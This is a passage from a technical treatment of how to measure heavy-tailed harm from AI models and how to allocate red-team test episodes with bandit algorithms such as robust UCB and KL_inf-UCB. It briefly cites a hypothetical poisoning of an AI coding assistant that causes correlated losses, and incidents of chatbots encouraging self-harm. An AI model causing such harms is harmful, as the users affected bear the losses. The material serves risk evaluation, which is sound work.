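The cyber figures come from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), and the nuclear ones from Hofert and Wüthrich (2012). Moscadelli (2004) estimated the bank indices from data that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision collected. Ibragimov and colleagues (2009) derived the earthquake range from seismic theory.

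Cyber losses are probably the best guide for AI misuse. If AI makes cyberattacks more frequent or more successful but doesn't change the damage per successful attack, then losses from AI-assisted attacks have the same tail index as past cyber losses, 0.6 to 0.7. Model A's index of 0.7 is at the upper end of that range. If AI also changes which targets attackers can reach, that index may no longer apply.

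The table isn't a random sample of losses, because Chen and Wang were looking for fields where infinite-mean models arise. They note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite mean. The bank study's estimates also leave it unclear for most business lines whether the mean is finite, despite the large sample. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, report that the study used over 40,000 losses and that six of the eight lines had an estimated index below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level.

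### The Hill estimator

These estimates are imprecise because they rest on a few extreme points. A standard method is the *Hill estimator*. Sort the $n$ losses from the largest, $X_{(1)}$, downwards and keep the top $k$. The estimate is

$$\hat\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(j)}}{X_{(k)}}\right)^{-1}.$$

If losses above a threshold follow a Pareto law, the logarithm of the ratio of a loss to the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The formula uses the $k$-th largest loss as the threshold, averages these logarithms and takes the reciprocal of the average to estimate $\alpha$.

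Real losses usually follow a power law only in the tail, so the smaller ones must be left out. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang set $k$, the number of largest losses kept, at 1% to 5% of the sample. A record of 1,000 losses then leaves 10 to 50 to work with.

Suppose the five largest losses are 100, 40, 20, 12 and 10. With $k=5$, the estimated tail index is 1.10, which implies a finite mean. If the largest loss had been 1,000, the estimate would be 0.73, which implies an infinite mean.

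Analysts plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a stretch where it stays level. Chen and Wang show such a stretch for the Alberta wildfires, at about 0.847, but they also mention AT&T stock data for which the plot never levels off. The estimator is also sensitive to dependence between losses. Another common check is to plot the average excess over a rising threshold and look for a straight line, but this fails when the mean is infinite.

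For independent losses with an exact Pareto tail, the Hill estimate of the tail index $\alpha$ has a standard error of roughly $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of extreme losses used. With 50 extreme losses and an estimate of 0.85, the 95% interval runs from about 0.61 to 1.09. The mean is infinite when $\alpha \leq 1$, so this interval is consistent with both a finite and an infinite mean.

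Model B has $\alpha = 0.9$. The team would typically need about 310 extreme losses from B to get an interval for $\alpha$ that stays below 1. If B's harms are exactly Pareto, every harm counts toward the 310, and the team needs about 31,000 episodes on B alone. If only the largest 5% of B's harms follow the power law, it needs about 620,000. Model A's index is further from 1, so 21 harms would be enough, but A's harms are so rare that collecting them takes about 21,000 episodes. If KL-UCB allocates 10,000 episodes among the models based on harm rate, the team would expect about 12 harms from B and fewer than one from A.

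Applying the estimator to judges' scores doesn't help. If the top $k$ scores on *SciHazard*'s scale are all 5, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the estimated tail index is infinite, so the tail looks as thin as possible however dangerous the answers are.

### What AI incident records contain

The Hill estimator needs ratios of losses to estimate a tail index, but databases of past AI incidents mostly offer ratings. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker and uses only the order of the ratings, because the steps between them may not be equal. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

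Whether the mean looks finite depends on the missing step size. Suppose the other 332 incidents are all rated 2 or higher. The number of incidents at or above a given level then falls from 332 at level 2 to 10 at level 5. If each step up means ten times the loss, this fall implies a tail index of about 0.5, and the mean looks infinite. If each step means twice the loss, the index is about 1.7, and the mean looks finite.

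Human raters also find mostly small harms. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, a set of hand-classified incidents, annotators rated the severity of 65 of 99 as negligible or minor, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. This is weak evidence against a heavy tail, because half of Model A's harms are below 2.7 and 90% are below 27, even though their mean is infinite.

The ratings are noisy too. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a pipeline of language models produces the Tracker's ratings. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* found that the tool and human raters sometimes disagreed widely on severity.

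Replacing the ratings with dollar amounts or casualty counts would not change which events get into the database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events. If larger losses are more likely to be covered, the reported losses have a heavier tail than the real ones, at least up to the size at which the press reports everything.

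It is also unclear what counts as one loss. Mengesha and colleagues looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching database entries from 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Some entries described one person, while another rested on a company's statement about its users. Treating the harms in that entry as one enormous loss gives a very different tail from treating them as thousands of separate losses.

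The frequency of harm is no easier to estimate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that incident databases can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies must report both collisions and miles driven.

Insurance claims would at least measure harm in dollars, but there are few of them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Risk Is Rising Fast* describes the loss situation as relatively calm. If harm is heavy-tailed, we would expect a long calm period anyway, so the calm record is weak evidence about future losses.

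### Arguments for a heavy tail

Without a measurement, the case for heavy-tailed AI harm rests on arguments about how the harm might arise. Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses per incident are growing as people give AI agents more consequential work, even though incidents per unit of use appear to have fallen by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. They conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. This trend is suggestive, but growing use alone would raise the largest loss on record under almost any distribution, because there are more draws. The rise is evidence for a heavy tail only if it is faster than a thin-tailed distribution would allow.

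A more specific mechanism is a failure that many users share. The reinsurer Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* describes a hypothetical insurer with 10,000 clients, of whom 2% make a routine cyber claim each year at an average cost of $250,000, so the insurer can expect to pay $50 million a year. Then someone poisons the AI coding assistant that 4,000 of the clients use. If each of them lost only the usual $250,000, the total would be $1 billion, twenty times a normal year. No client's loss needs to be unusual, so estimating a tail index from individual claims would miss this risk, as would red-teaming one conversation at a time.

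*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes a mathematical model in which an AI system stays in a safe state until a control parameter, such as computing resources or the strength of attacks, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a state with large losses.

A simple version shows where a power law can come from. Let $u$ be the distance past the critical value, with a positive, continuous density near 0, and suppose the loss is $u^{-k}$ for some $k>0$. The loss exceeds a large $y$ when $u$ lies between 0 and $y^{-1/k}$, so

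$$P(\text{loss} > y) \approx c\,y^{-1/k}$$

for a constant $c$. This is a Pareto tail with $\alpha = 1/k$, and the mean is infinite if $k \ge 1$. Chen and Wang give an example that amounts to $k=1$: if $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $1/U$ has infinite mean. Dividing by an ordinary quantity that can come close to zero is enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that losses grow without limit as the system approaches the threshold from above. In Perrier's own working example, a fold, the new state grows only like $\sqrt{u}$. If the loss is a power of that state, it has a power-law tail only if the control parameter has one. Perrier uses no data on AI systems, so the model provides a possible mechanism but no estimate of $\alpha$.

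### Is an infinite mean a sensible model?

One objection to an infinite mean is that real losses are finite. A company can't lose more than it is worth, and the world contains only so much money and so many people. On this view, the infinite mean is an artefact of extending a fitted curve past the point where it makes sense.

The *dual-distribution method* builds on this objection while keeping the heavy-tailed fit. The analyst chooses a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $H$ for the loss $y$, and transforms each loss into

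$$z = L - H\ln\frac{H-y}{H-L}.$$

The transformation hardly changes losses far below $H$. With $L=1$ and $H$ at one million, a loss of 1,000 becomes 1,000.5, while a loss of 900,000 becomes about 2.3 million. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a power-law tail to them, even one with $\alpha \le 1$. Reversing the transformation then gives a distribution that ends at $H$, with a finite mean and CVaR.

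Suppose the Pareto severities of Models A and B describe the transformed losses. With $H$ at one million, the mean harm per episode is 0.19 for A and 0.29 for B. With $H$ at one billion, it is 1.50 for A and 0.67 for B. The method gives each model a finite mean, but the choice of $H$ still determines which model has the higher mean harm, as it does with a plain cap.

For a bank, $H$ has a natural value, since the bank can't lose more than its entire worth. AI harm has no comparable figure. A company deploying a chatbot might use its own value, but that leaves out damage to everyone else. Trout and colleagues compare the worst cases, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, with the Covid-19 pandemic, whose US losses they put at roughly $20 trillion. It would be easy to defend values of $H$ that differ by a factor of a thousand, which is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

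Chen and Wang still reply that infinite-mean models often fit loss data better, although Chen and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure real data come from one. Their mathematics gives another reason to take the infinite-mean case seriously. Averaging normally makes extremes rarer, but for independent Pareto losses with $\alpha \le 1$, the average of several losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. Chen and colleagues prove that a similar effect holds for truncated losses if the cap is high enough. A distribution can therefore have a finite mean while its averages still show this effect at every sample size a red team could reach, so a cap alone doesn't make it safe to rely on averages.

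If an infinite mean can't be ruled out, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the ordering of the data, such as quantiles, over methods based on means and variances. The chance that harm exceeds a fixed level is also well defined, however heavy the tail is. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use fixed levels to define catastrophic risk: the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A red team could rank A and B by their chances of exceeding such a level without choosing $H$, but it would still need a severity model to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss from its test results.

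## UCB for heavy tails with a known moment bound

Harm can also have a finite mean but an infinite variance, as a Pareto severity does when its tail index $\alpha$ is above 1 and no higher than 2. The gaps in mean harm are then finite, so regret is well defined again, and a UCB rule can keep it growing like $\ln T$. For this, the team has to replace the ordinary average with a more robust estimate and know in advance a limit on how heavy the tails are. Models A and B have indices below 1, so this theory doesn't cover them unless the team caps harm.

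### Why the ordinary average fails

Suppose the harm from each episode on a model follows a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 1.5$ and mean 3. After 100 episodes, a single harm above 300 adds more than the true mean to the average. The chance of seeing such a harm in those 100 episodes is about 1.9%. For exponential harms with the same mean, it would be below $10^{-41}$.

Hoeffding's inequality, the source of UCB1's margin, doesn't apply to harms like these. Bubeck and colleagues work out what remains true of the ordinary average when the team knows only that the variance is at most $v$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ draws overshoots the mean by no more than

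$$\sqrt{\frac{3v}{\delta n}}.$$

For light-tailed scores with a comparable spread, the margin is $\sqrt{2v\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. At the confidence level UCB needs, $\delta = t^{-2}$, with $t = 10{,}000$, the heavy-tailed margin is about $17{,}300\sqrt{v/n}$ and the light-tailed one about $6.1\sqrt{v/n}$. A better proof couldn't narrow the heavy-tailed margin much, because Bubeck and colleagues give a distribution, zero except for one rare large value, that requires a margin of this order.

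If the team keeps the ordinary average and a narrow margin, it wastes tests on mild models that happened to produce one large harm. A harm of $n\Delta$ raises an average over $n$ tests by the gap $\Delta$, and with Pareto harms the chance of one that large in $n$ tests is roughly $n(n\Delta)^{-\alpha}$. Summing these chances over every $n$ up to $T$ shows that the number of wasted tests grows like $T^{2-\alpha}$ when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$.

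### Three robust estimates of the mean

Bubeck and colleagues assume that for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, every arm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|X|^{1+\varepsilon}\right] \le u,$$

and that the team knows both $\varepsilon$ and $u$. The case $\varepsilon = 1$ means finite variance, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ allows heavier tails. A Pareto harm meets the condition only if $\alpha > 1+\varepsilon$, and its moment is then $\alpha/(\alpha-1-\varepsilon)$. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, $u$ must be at least 15. Without a correct $\varepsilon$ and $u$ the guarantees below lapse, and Genalti and Metelli (2026), in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, note that these are the quantities hardest to infer from limited observations.

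If nine harms from one model are 0, 2, 1, 0, 90, 3, 1, 0 and 2, their average is 11. Without the 90, it would be about 1.1.

The *truncated mean* counts any harm above a threshold as 0 and then averages as usual. With a threshold of 10, the nine harms average 1. The threshold for the $i$-th test of an arm is

$$\left(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

so it rises as the data accumulate. With $u = 15$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, it is about 23 for the 100th test and 120 for the 1,000th. A harm of 50 would count as 0 in the 100th test and in full in the 1,000th. A low threshold biases the estimate downwards and a high one lets single draws dominate, and this formula keeps the two errors at about the same size.

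The *median of means* splits the tests into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. If the nine harms are split into three blocks of three, the block averages are 1, 31 and 1, so the estimate is 1. One huge harm can distort only one block's average, and the median is wrong only if about half the averages are. Bubeck and colleagues choose blocks long enough that each average is too high with probability at most 1/4. With $k$ blocks, the chance that the median is too high is then at most $e^{-k/8}$.

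A serious drawback of the median of means for red-teaming is that it stays at 0 until about half of the blocks contain a harm. At $\delta = 10^{-8}$ the recipe requires 148 blocks. Model B does harm in 1% of episodes, so a block needs about 69 tests to have an even chance of containing a harm, and the estimate for B would typically be 0 until the team had run more than 10,000 tests. Model A would need about 100,000.

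*Catoni's estimator* reduces the pull of large harms without discarding them. It is the value $\hat\mu$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(\lambda(X_i-\hat\mu)\big)=0,$$

where $\psi$ is an increasing function that grows only logarithmically for large inputs, and the team sets $\lambda$ from the variance bound, $n$ and $\delta$. If $\psi(x)$ were simply $x$, the solution would be the ordinary average. One permitted choice is $\psi(x) = \ln(1+x+x^2/2)$ for positive $x$, with the mirror image for negative $x$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimate for the nine harms is about 6.

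None of these estimates shows whether the 90 was a fluke or a harm that the model produces regularly. The margin has to cover that doubt. Robust UCB, the rule that Bubeck and colleagues build on these estimates, gives each arm the index

$$\hat\mu_a + u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}\left(\frac{c\ln t^2}{N_a}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the estimator. When the variance is finite, the margins are $4\sqrt{u\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for the truncated mean, about $14\sqrt{v\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for the median of means and $2\sqrt{v\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for Catoni's estimator. The last two use the variance $v$ instead of the raw moment $u$, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them. The truncated mean lacks this property because it truncates around zero, but harm has a natural zero, so a red team loses little.

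Catoni's estimator has the narrowest margin, but Bubeck and colleagues use it only when the variance is finite. Its guarantee also requires at least $8\ln t$ tests of each arm, or 74 at $t = 10{,}000$. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to infinite variance with an estimator that doesn't use the moment bound. Its margin is wider and grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of a fractional power of it.

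The estimators also differ in how much computation and memory they need. Catoni's needs every past score. Bubeck and colleagues say that the truncated mean takes constant time and memory per test, but Agrawal and colleagues point out that its thresholds depend on $\delta$, which changes with $t$, so the team can't simply keep a running total. For 10,000 episodes, either estimator needs trivial resources compared with running the tests.

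### How many tests a weak arm needs

Call $u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ the *scale*. The team can mostly stop testing an arm once its margin is smaller than its gap. Ignoring constants, this means

$$\text{scale}\times\left(\frac{\ln T}{n}\right)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)} = \text{gap},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
n = \ln T\left(\frac{\text{scale}}{\text{gap}}\right)^{(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}.$$

*Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) gives the same count for robust UCB with known parameters. The number of tests is still logarithmic in $T$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the exponent is 2, as in UCB1, so a finite variance is enough for the usual rate. As $\varepsilon$ falls towards 0, the exponent goes to infinity.

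Suppose the scale is 5 and the gap is 1.

| $\varepsilon$ | Exponent | Multiplier of $\ln T$ | Tests at $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | about 230 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 125 | about 1,150 |
| 0.1 | 11 | about 49 million | about 450 million |

In the last row the regret is still logarithmic, but the rate is useless to a team with 10,000 episodes. A Pareto harm with $\alpha = 1.1$ is a case like this even though its mean is only 11, because its $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.1.

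A cleverer estimator would not bring the number down. Suppose the weak arm has returned 0 in every test and the best arm has mean 1. To drop the weak arm, the team must rule out every distribution with a mean above 1 that satisfies the moment bound. The hardest one to rule out puts its whole mean into a single rare harm. Let that harm have probability $p$ and size $1/p$, which makes the mean exactly 1. Its moment of order $1+\varepsilon$ is $p^{-\varepsilon}$, and setting this equal to $u$ gives

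$$p = \left(\frac{1}{\text{scale}}\right)^{(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}.$$

This is a harm of 25 in 1 episode out of 25 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and a harm of 49 million in 1 episode out of 49 million at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. By Hölder's inequality, harm cannot be rarer than this under any permitted distribution with that mean. The KL divergence from an arm that always returns 0 is $-\ln(1-p)$, which is very close to $p$ when $p$ is small. The Lai–Robbins bound therefore requires about $\ln T/p$ tests, which is the number in the table. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no consistent policy can improve the dependence on the gap.

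The logarithmic formula assumes the gaps stay fixed as $T$ grows. If the gaps can be chosen to make the problem as hard as possible for a given $T$, Bubeck and colleagues show that every policy has regret of at least order $T^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$ on some problem with $u = 1$. This bound is $\sqrt{T}$ at $\varepsilon = 1$, but $T^{0.91}$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is close to the linear regret of a team that learns nothing. Lee and colleagues prove that robust UCB's worst-case regret is higher than this bound by a factor of $(\ln T)^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, or about 3 at $T = 10{,}000$ with finite variance.

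The theory applies to Models A and B if harm is capped at one million, and B is then more harmful by a gap of 0.10. A's second moment is about 97,000, which gives a scale of about 312 and a ratio of scale to gap of about 3,100. Squaring the ratio and multiplying by $\ln T$ gives about 89 million tests of A, before any constants. Dividing every harm by a million and using the tuned UCB for bounded scores would give a guarantee of about $4.6\times 10^{14}$ tests. The moment bound therefore gives a much smaller number than the cap alone, but that number is still far too large to be useful with a budget of 10,000 tests.

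### KL_inf-UCB

Robust UCB has the right exponent but generous constants. Agrawal and colleagues remove the excess with a rule called $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$-UCB, which extends KL-UCB to distributions with a bounded moment. Let $\hat\nu_a$ be the empirical distribution of an arm's harms, which gives each observed harm equal weight. The index is the largest mean that the data and the moment bound together still allow:

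$$U_a(t) = \max\left\{\mathbb{E}_\kappa[X] : \mathbb{E}_\kappa\left[|X|^{1+\varepsilon}\right]\le u,\ \ N_a\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\nu_a,\kappa)\le g_a(t)\right\}.$$

The threshold in their main theorem is

$$g_a(t) = \ln t + 2\ln\ln t + 2\ln(1+N_a) + 1.$$

For a model that has shown no harm in $n$ tests, the index is the scale times $p^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $p = 1-e^{-g_a(t)/n}$ is the most probability that the alternative distributions $\kappa$ can put on harm. With a scale of 5, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$-UCB index is 2.3 after 100 harmless tests. Robust UCB with the truncated mean gives 8.6, even though the moment bound alone rules out any mean above 5. The index falls below 1 after about 7,400 harmless tests with robust UCB and about 680 with $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$-UCB, or about 226 if the latter's threshold is reduced to $\ln t$.

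Agrawal and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing the two kinds of interval. The proof for the truncated mean controls only the harm after truncation, whereas a limit on KL divergence controls every function of the harm at once, including all its truncated versions. The KL interval is therefore narrower, except for small differences in the threshold.

They prove that the expected number of tests on a weak arm is at most $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ plus slower-growing terms, so the leading term matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. The largest of the remaining terms grows like $(\ln T)^{2/3}$, with a coefficient that depends on the arms. At $T = 10{,}000$, $(\ln T)^{2/3}$ is 4.4 and $\ln T$ is 9.2.

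Computing an arm's index means solving an optimisation problem that gains one term with every test of that arm. If the index is recomputed after each episode, total computation grows like $T^2$. Agrawal and colleagues reduce this by running tests in batches. When an arm has the highest index, the team increases its number of tests by a fraction $\eta$ before recomputing. With $\eta = 0.1$, a model with 500 tests gets 50 more. Total computation falls to order $T\ln\ln T$, while the upper bound on the number of tests of weak arms rises by a factor of $1+\eta$. Batching also suits a red team that runs many episodes in parallel.

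In simulations with two generalised Pareto arms, robust UCB had about 40 times the regret of $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$-UCB on an easy problem and about 19 times on a harder one with heavier tails. These comparisons used the reduced threshold $\ln t$, for which the main theorem gives no guarantee. With that threshold, regret on the easy problem stayed below the asymptotic lower bound even over long runs. The threshold from the theorem gave much higher regret.

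### The chance of a very bad run

Low expected regret is compatible with a small chance of disaster. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study policies that attain the Lai–Robbins bound when scores come from one-parameter families with light tails. For most continuous families, such as normal scores with a known variance, they prove that

$$P(R_T > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

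for $x$ between a small power of $T$ and a fixed fraction of $T$, where $R_T$ now means the regret of a single run and the approximation concerns only the exponent. A run that wastes a large share of its $T$ tests thus has a probability of order $1/T$. Such runs add only a constant to the expected regret, but they add an amount of order $T$ to the expected square of the regret. The average can grow like $\ln T$ while the mean square grows roughly like $T$.

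Fan and Glynn show that the usual cause is the one Garivier and Cappé describe, a poor start by the best arm. Suppose the most harmful model, with distribution $\nu_1$, happens to produce early scores that look like draws from a milder distribution $\tilde\nu$, whose mean is below that of the second-best arm, $\mu_2$. An optimal policy tests such an arm only about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\tilde\nu,\mu_2)$ times before it mostly turns to others. The chance that the bad luck lasts that long is roughly

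$$T^{-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\nu,\nu_1)/\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}(\tilde\nu,\mu_2)}.$$

The ratio in the exponent is never below 1, because $\nu_1$ is itself one of the distributions with a mean above $\mu_2$. If, for every pair of arms, we can choose $\tilde\nu$ to bring the ratio as close to 1 as we like, the class is *discrimination equivalent*, and regret has the $1/x$ tail.

For 0-or-1 scores, the worst luck is a run of harmless episodes. For Models C and B the ratio is $\ln 0.98/\ln 0.99$, or about 2.01, which gives the exponent in B's $x^{-2}$ tail. If B's harm rate were 1.9%, the ratio would fall to 1.05. Fan and Glynn prove that in every family they consider, the tail approaches $1/x$ as the two best arms get closer.

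The opposite kind of bad luck, in which a mild model looks too harmful for most of the run, is far less likely. With light tails, this would require a number of unusually high scores proportional to $T$, and the probability of that falls exponentially in $T$. With heavy tails and an ordinary average, one enormous harm would be enough, so robust estimates also protect against this kind of bad run.

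Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to heavy-tailed harm. They prove that under $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$-UCB with a correct moment bound, the chance of running more than $x$ tests on the second-best arm falls at least about as fast as $1/x$, and on the third-best arm at least about as fast as $1/x^2$. The tail of the regret is therefore no heavier under heavy-tailed harm than in the worst light-tailed cases.

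They also show that neither the moment-bounded class nor the class of all scores in a fixed interval is discrimination equivalent, so a $1/x$ tail isn't inevitable in either class. The exact rate is unknown for both, but the upper and lower limits coincide when scores can take only a fixed, finite set of values, as most judges' ratings do. The counterexample for the moment-bounded class is a best arm that returns exactly 1 every time and so can't have an unlucky start. A model whose harm varies from episode to episode can have one, so the counterexample gives a red team little reason to expect to avoid the $1/x$ tail.

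Testing the apparently weak arms more often makes bad runs rarer. Fan and Glynn divide the KL divergence in KL-UCB's index by $1+b$, which multiplies the expected number of tests on weak arms by $1+b$ to leading order. The chance of regret above $x$ then falls at least about as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. They also prove that no policy can guarantee this protection with a smaller increase in expected tests on weak arms. With $b = 1$ and 0-or-1 scores, the leading terms for Models A and B double from 570 and 2,950 tests to 1,140 and 5,900, or 70% of the budget together.

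Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider accepting a larger increase in expected regret. If the team knows $T$ in advance and accepts expected regret of order $T^\beta$ for some $\beta > 0$, the chance of regret well above that level can fall exponentially in $T^\beta$, up to logarithmic factors. At $\beta = 1/2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the growth term in expected regret rises from $\ln T \approx 9.2$ to $\sqrt{T} = 100$. Both this trade-off and Fan and Glynn's repair are proved only for light-tailed scores, so neither gives a guarantee when harm itself is heavy-tailed.

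## Why logarithmic regret fails when the tail is unknown

Robust UCB keeps regret logarithmic only because the team supplies a bound on how heavy the tails can be. A red team testing a new model has little basis for choosing that bound. When the team is looking for the safest model, a policy can work out the bound from the harms seen so far and still keep regret logarithmic, but no policy can do this when the team is looking for the most harmful one.

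### A rare harm that the tests would miss

When every harm counts as 1, Models B and C have mean harms of 0.01 and 0.02. The team is looking for the most harmful model, but this time it doesn't know that harm never exceeds 1. To stop testing B, it has to rule out every distribution that would make B worse than C. One such distribution is identical to B's except that one episode in a million causes a harm of 20,000, which raises the mean to about 0.03.

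In general, we can keep an arm's distribution with weight $1-\gamma$ and put the remaining weight $\gamma$ on a single value $x$:

$$\nu' = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_a + \gamma\,\delta_x, \qquad \text{mean of } \nu' = (1-\gamma)\mu_a + \gamma x.$$

Every outcome that arm $a$ can produce keeps at least $1-\gamma$ of its old probability. The logarithm inside the KL divergence is therefore never more than $-\ln(1-\gamma)$, so

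$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a,\nu') \le -\ln(1-\gamma) \approx \gamma.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the size of the harm, $x$, so we can make $\gamma$ as small as we like and then choose $x$ large enough to raise the mean above any target. Hence $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf} = 0$.

When the team knew that harm never exceeds 1, the Lai–Robbins formula gave about 2,950 tests of B at $T = 10{,}000$. Ruling out the one-in-a-million harm takes about 9.2 million tests, and ruling out a harm of 20 million in one episode in a billion takes 9.2 billion. Considering ever rarer and larger harms raises this number without limit, so the Lai–Robbins bound is infinite. A moment bound like Agrawal and colleagues' prevents this construction because it limits how large $x$ can be for a given $\gamma$.

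The same construction shows that data alone cannot give an upper bound on a model's mean harm. Suppose a model shows no harm in 10,000 tests, and a statistical rule gives $U$ as the 95% upper confidence bound on its mean harm. A model that does harm with probability 1 in 10,000 per test has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and the rule would then give the same $U$. If each harm is larger than $10{,}000\,U$, that model's mean harm exceeds $U$, so the bound is wrong at least 37% of the time instead of at most 5%.

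Bahadur and Savage proved general results of this kind in a 1956 paper on the nonexistence of certain statistical procedures. Genalti and Metelli cite it for the difficulty of estimating $\varepsilon$ and $u$. A large $u$ is hard to detect because the harm that would reveal it is missing from the sample.

### No consistent policy has logarithmic regret

Ashutosh, Kagrecha and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit algorithms*, turned this into a theorem about policies. They consider all distributions with a finite moment of some order above 1, where the team knows neither the order nor the size of the moment. If a policy is consistent on this whole class, then on every problem with at least one weak arm

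$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{R_T}{\ln T} = \infty.$$

This applies even to easy problems, such as one where every harm is 0 or 1, because the same policy must also work on harder ones.

The theorem also holds for the class of all bounded distributions when the team doesn't know the bound. The obstruction therefore arises whenever the team doesn't know how large a harm could be, even if the tails aren't heavy.

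It follows that any policy with logarithmic regret on a narrower class is fragile. If the team gives robust UCB too small a $u$, there are problems on which its regret grows like a power of $T$. For example, suppose a policy gives up on a model after $100\ln T$ tests that all returned 0, but the model does an enormous harm once in 1,000 episodes. The chance that the tests miss it is

$$0.999^{\,100\ln T} \approx T^{-0.1}.$$

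At $T = 10{,}000$, that is 921 tests and a 40% chance of missing the harm. When the tests miss it, the team spends nearly all its remaining episodes on the wrong model, so expected regret is at least of order $T^{0.9}$. Doubling the number of tests would help against this harm, but not against one ten times rarer.

### A slowly growing margin

Ashutosh and colleagues get close to logarithmic regret by widening the confidence margin with a factor $f(t)$, such as $(\ln t)^2$, that grows without limit but more slowly than any power of $t$. This factor eventually exceeds whatever constant the true tails require.

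For light-tailed scores, their margin is $\sqrt{f(t)\ln t/N_a}$. For heavy tails, their rule takes the truncated mean with threshold $f(t)$ and adds

$$\frac{1}{\ln f(t)} + \frac{16 f(t)\ln t}{N_a}.$$

The term $1/\ln f(t)$ allows for the large harms that the rule discarded, and the other term allows for sampling error. Neither uses $\varepsilon$ or $u$. Once $T$ passes a threshold that depends on the true $\varepsilon$ and $u$, regret is at most

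$$\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\left(\frac{32 f(T)\ln T}{1-\dfrac{2}{\Delta_a\ln f(T)}} + 4\Delta_a\right).$$

A slower-growing $f$ brings this closer to $\ln T$. For scores with unknown bounds, *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (2020) likewise finds that a simple UCB rule can achieve any rate that grows faster than $\ln T$.

This drawback is severe at the horizons a red team works with. With $f(t) = (\ln t)^2$ and $t = 10{,}000$, the rule discards every harm above 85. Its margin is $0.225 + 12{,}500/N_a$, or about 1.5 even for a model that has received the entire budget. If the variance is finite, the scale is 5 and the gap is 1, the guarantee begins only after about 1.3 million episodes.

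For Models A and B with harm capped at one million, the gap is 0.10, and the guarantee is uninformative until $1/\ln f(t)$ falls below 0.05. The number of episodes this takes has more than 9,500 digits. A faster-growing $f$ would reduce that number but increase regret afterward.

A rough guess about the tails helps because the team can use it to choose a constant to add to $f$. This brings the threshold close to zero if the guess is about right, and the policy stays consistent even if the guess is wrong. Ashutosh and colleagues tried this on two normal arms with standard deviations of 1 and 10, using a guess of 8, and regret fell. This is probably the most usable idea here for a red team, which could start with a severity estimate from cyber losses even though the estimate might be wrong.

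In another of their simulations, the slower $f$ gave lower regret even at short horizons, where in theory it might do worse. They attribute this to loose bounds. Both simulations used normally distributed scores, so they are weak evidence about heavy-tailed harm.

Nearly logarithmic regret also has a cost on the hardest problems. Suppose a policy's regret grows like $T^c$ on any fixed problem, and like $T^d$ when the problem is as hard as possible for each $T$, relative to the scale $u^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. Genalti and Metelli prove that a policy that doesn't know $u$ must satisfy

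$$c + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,d \ \ge\ \frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

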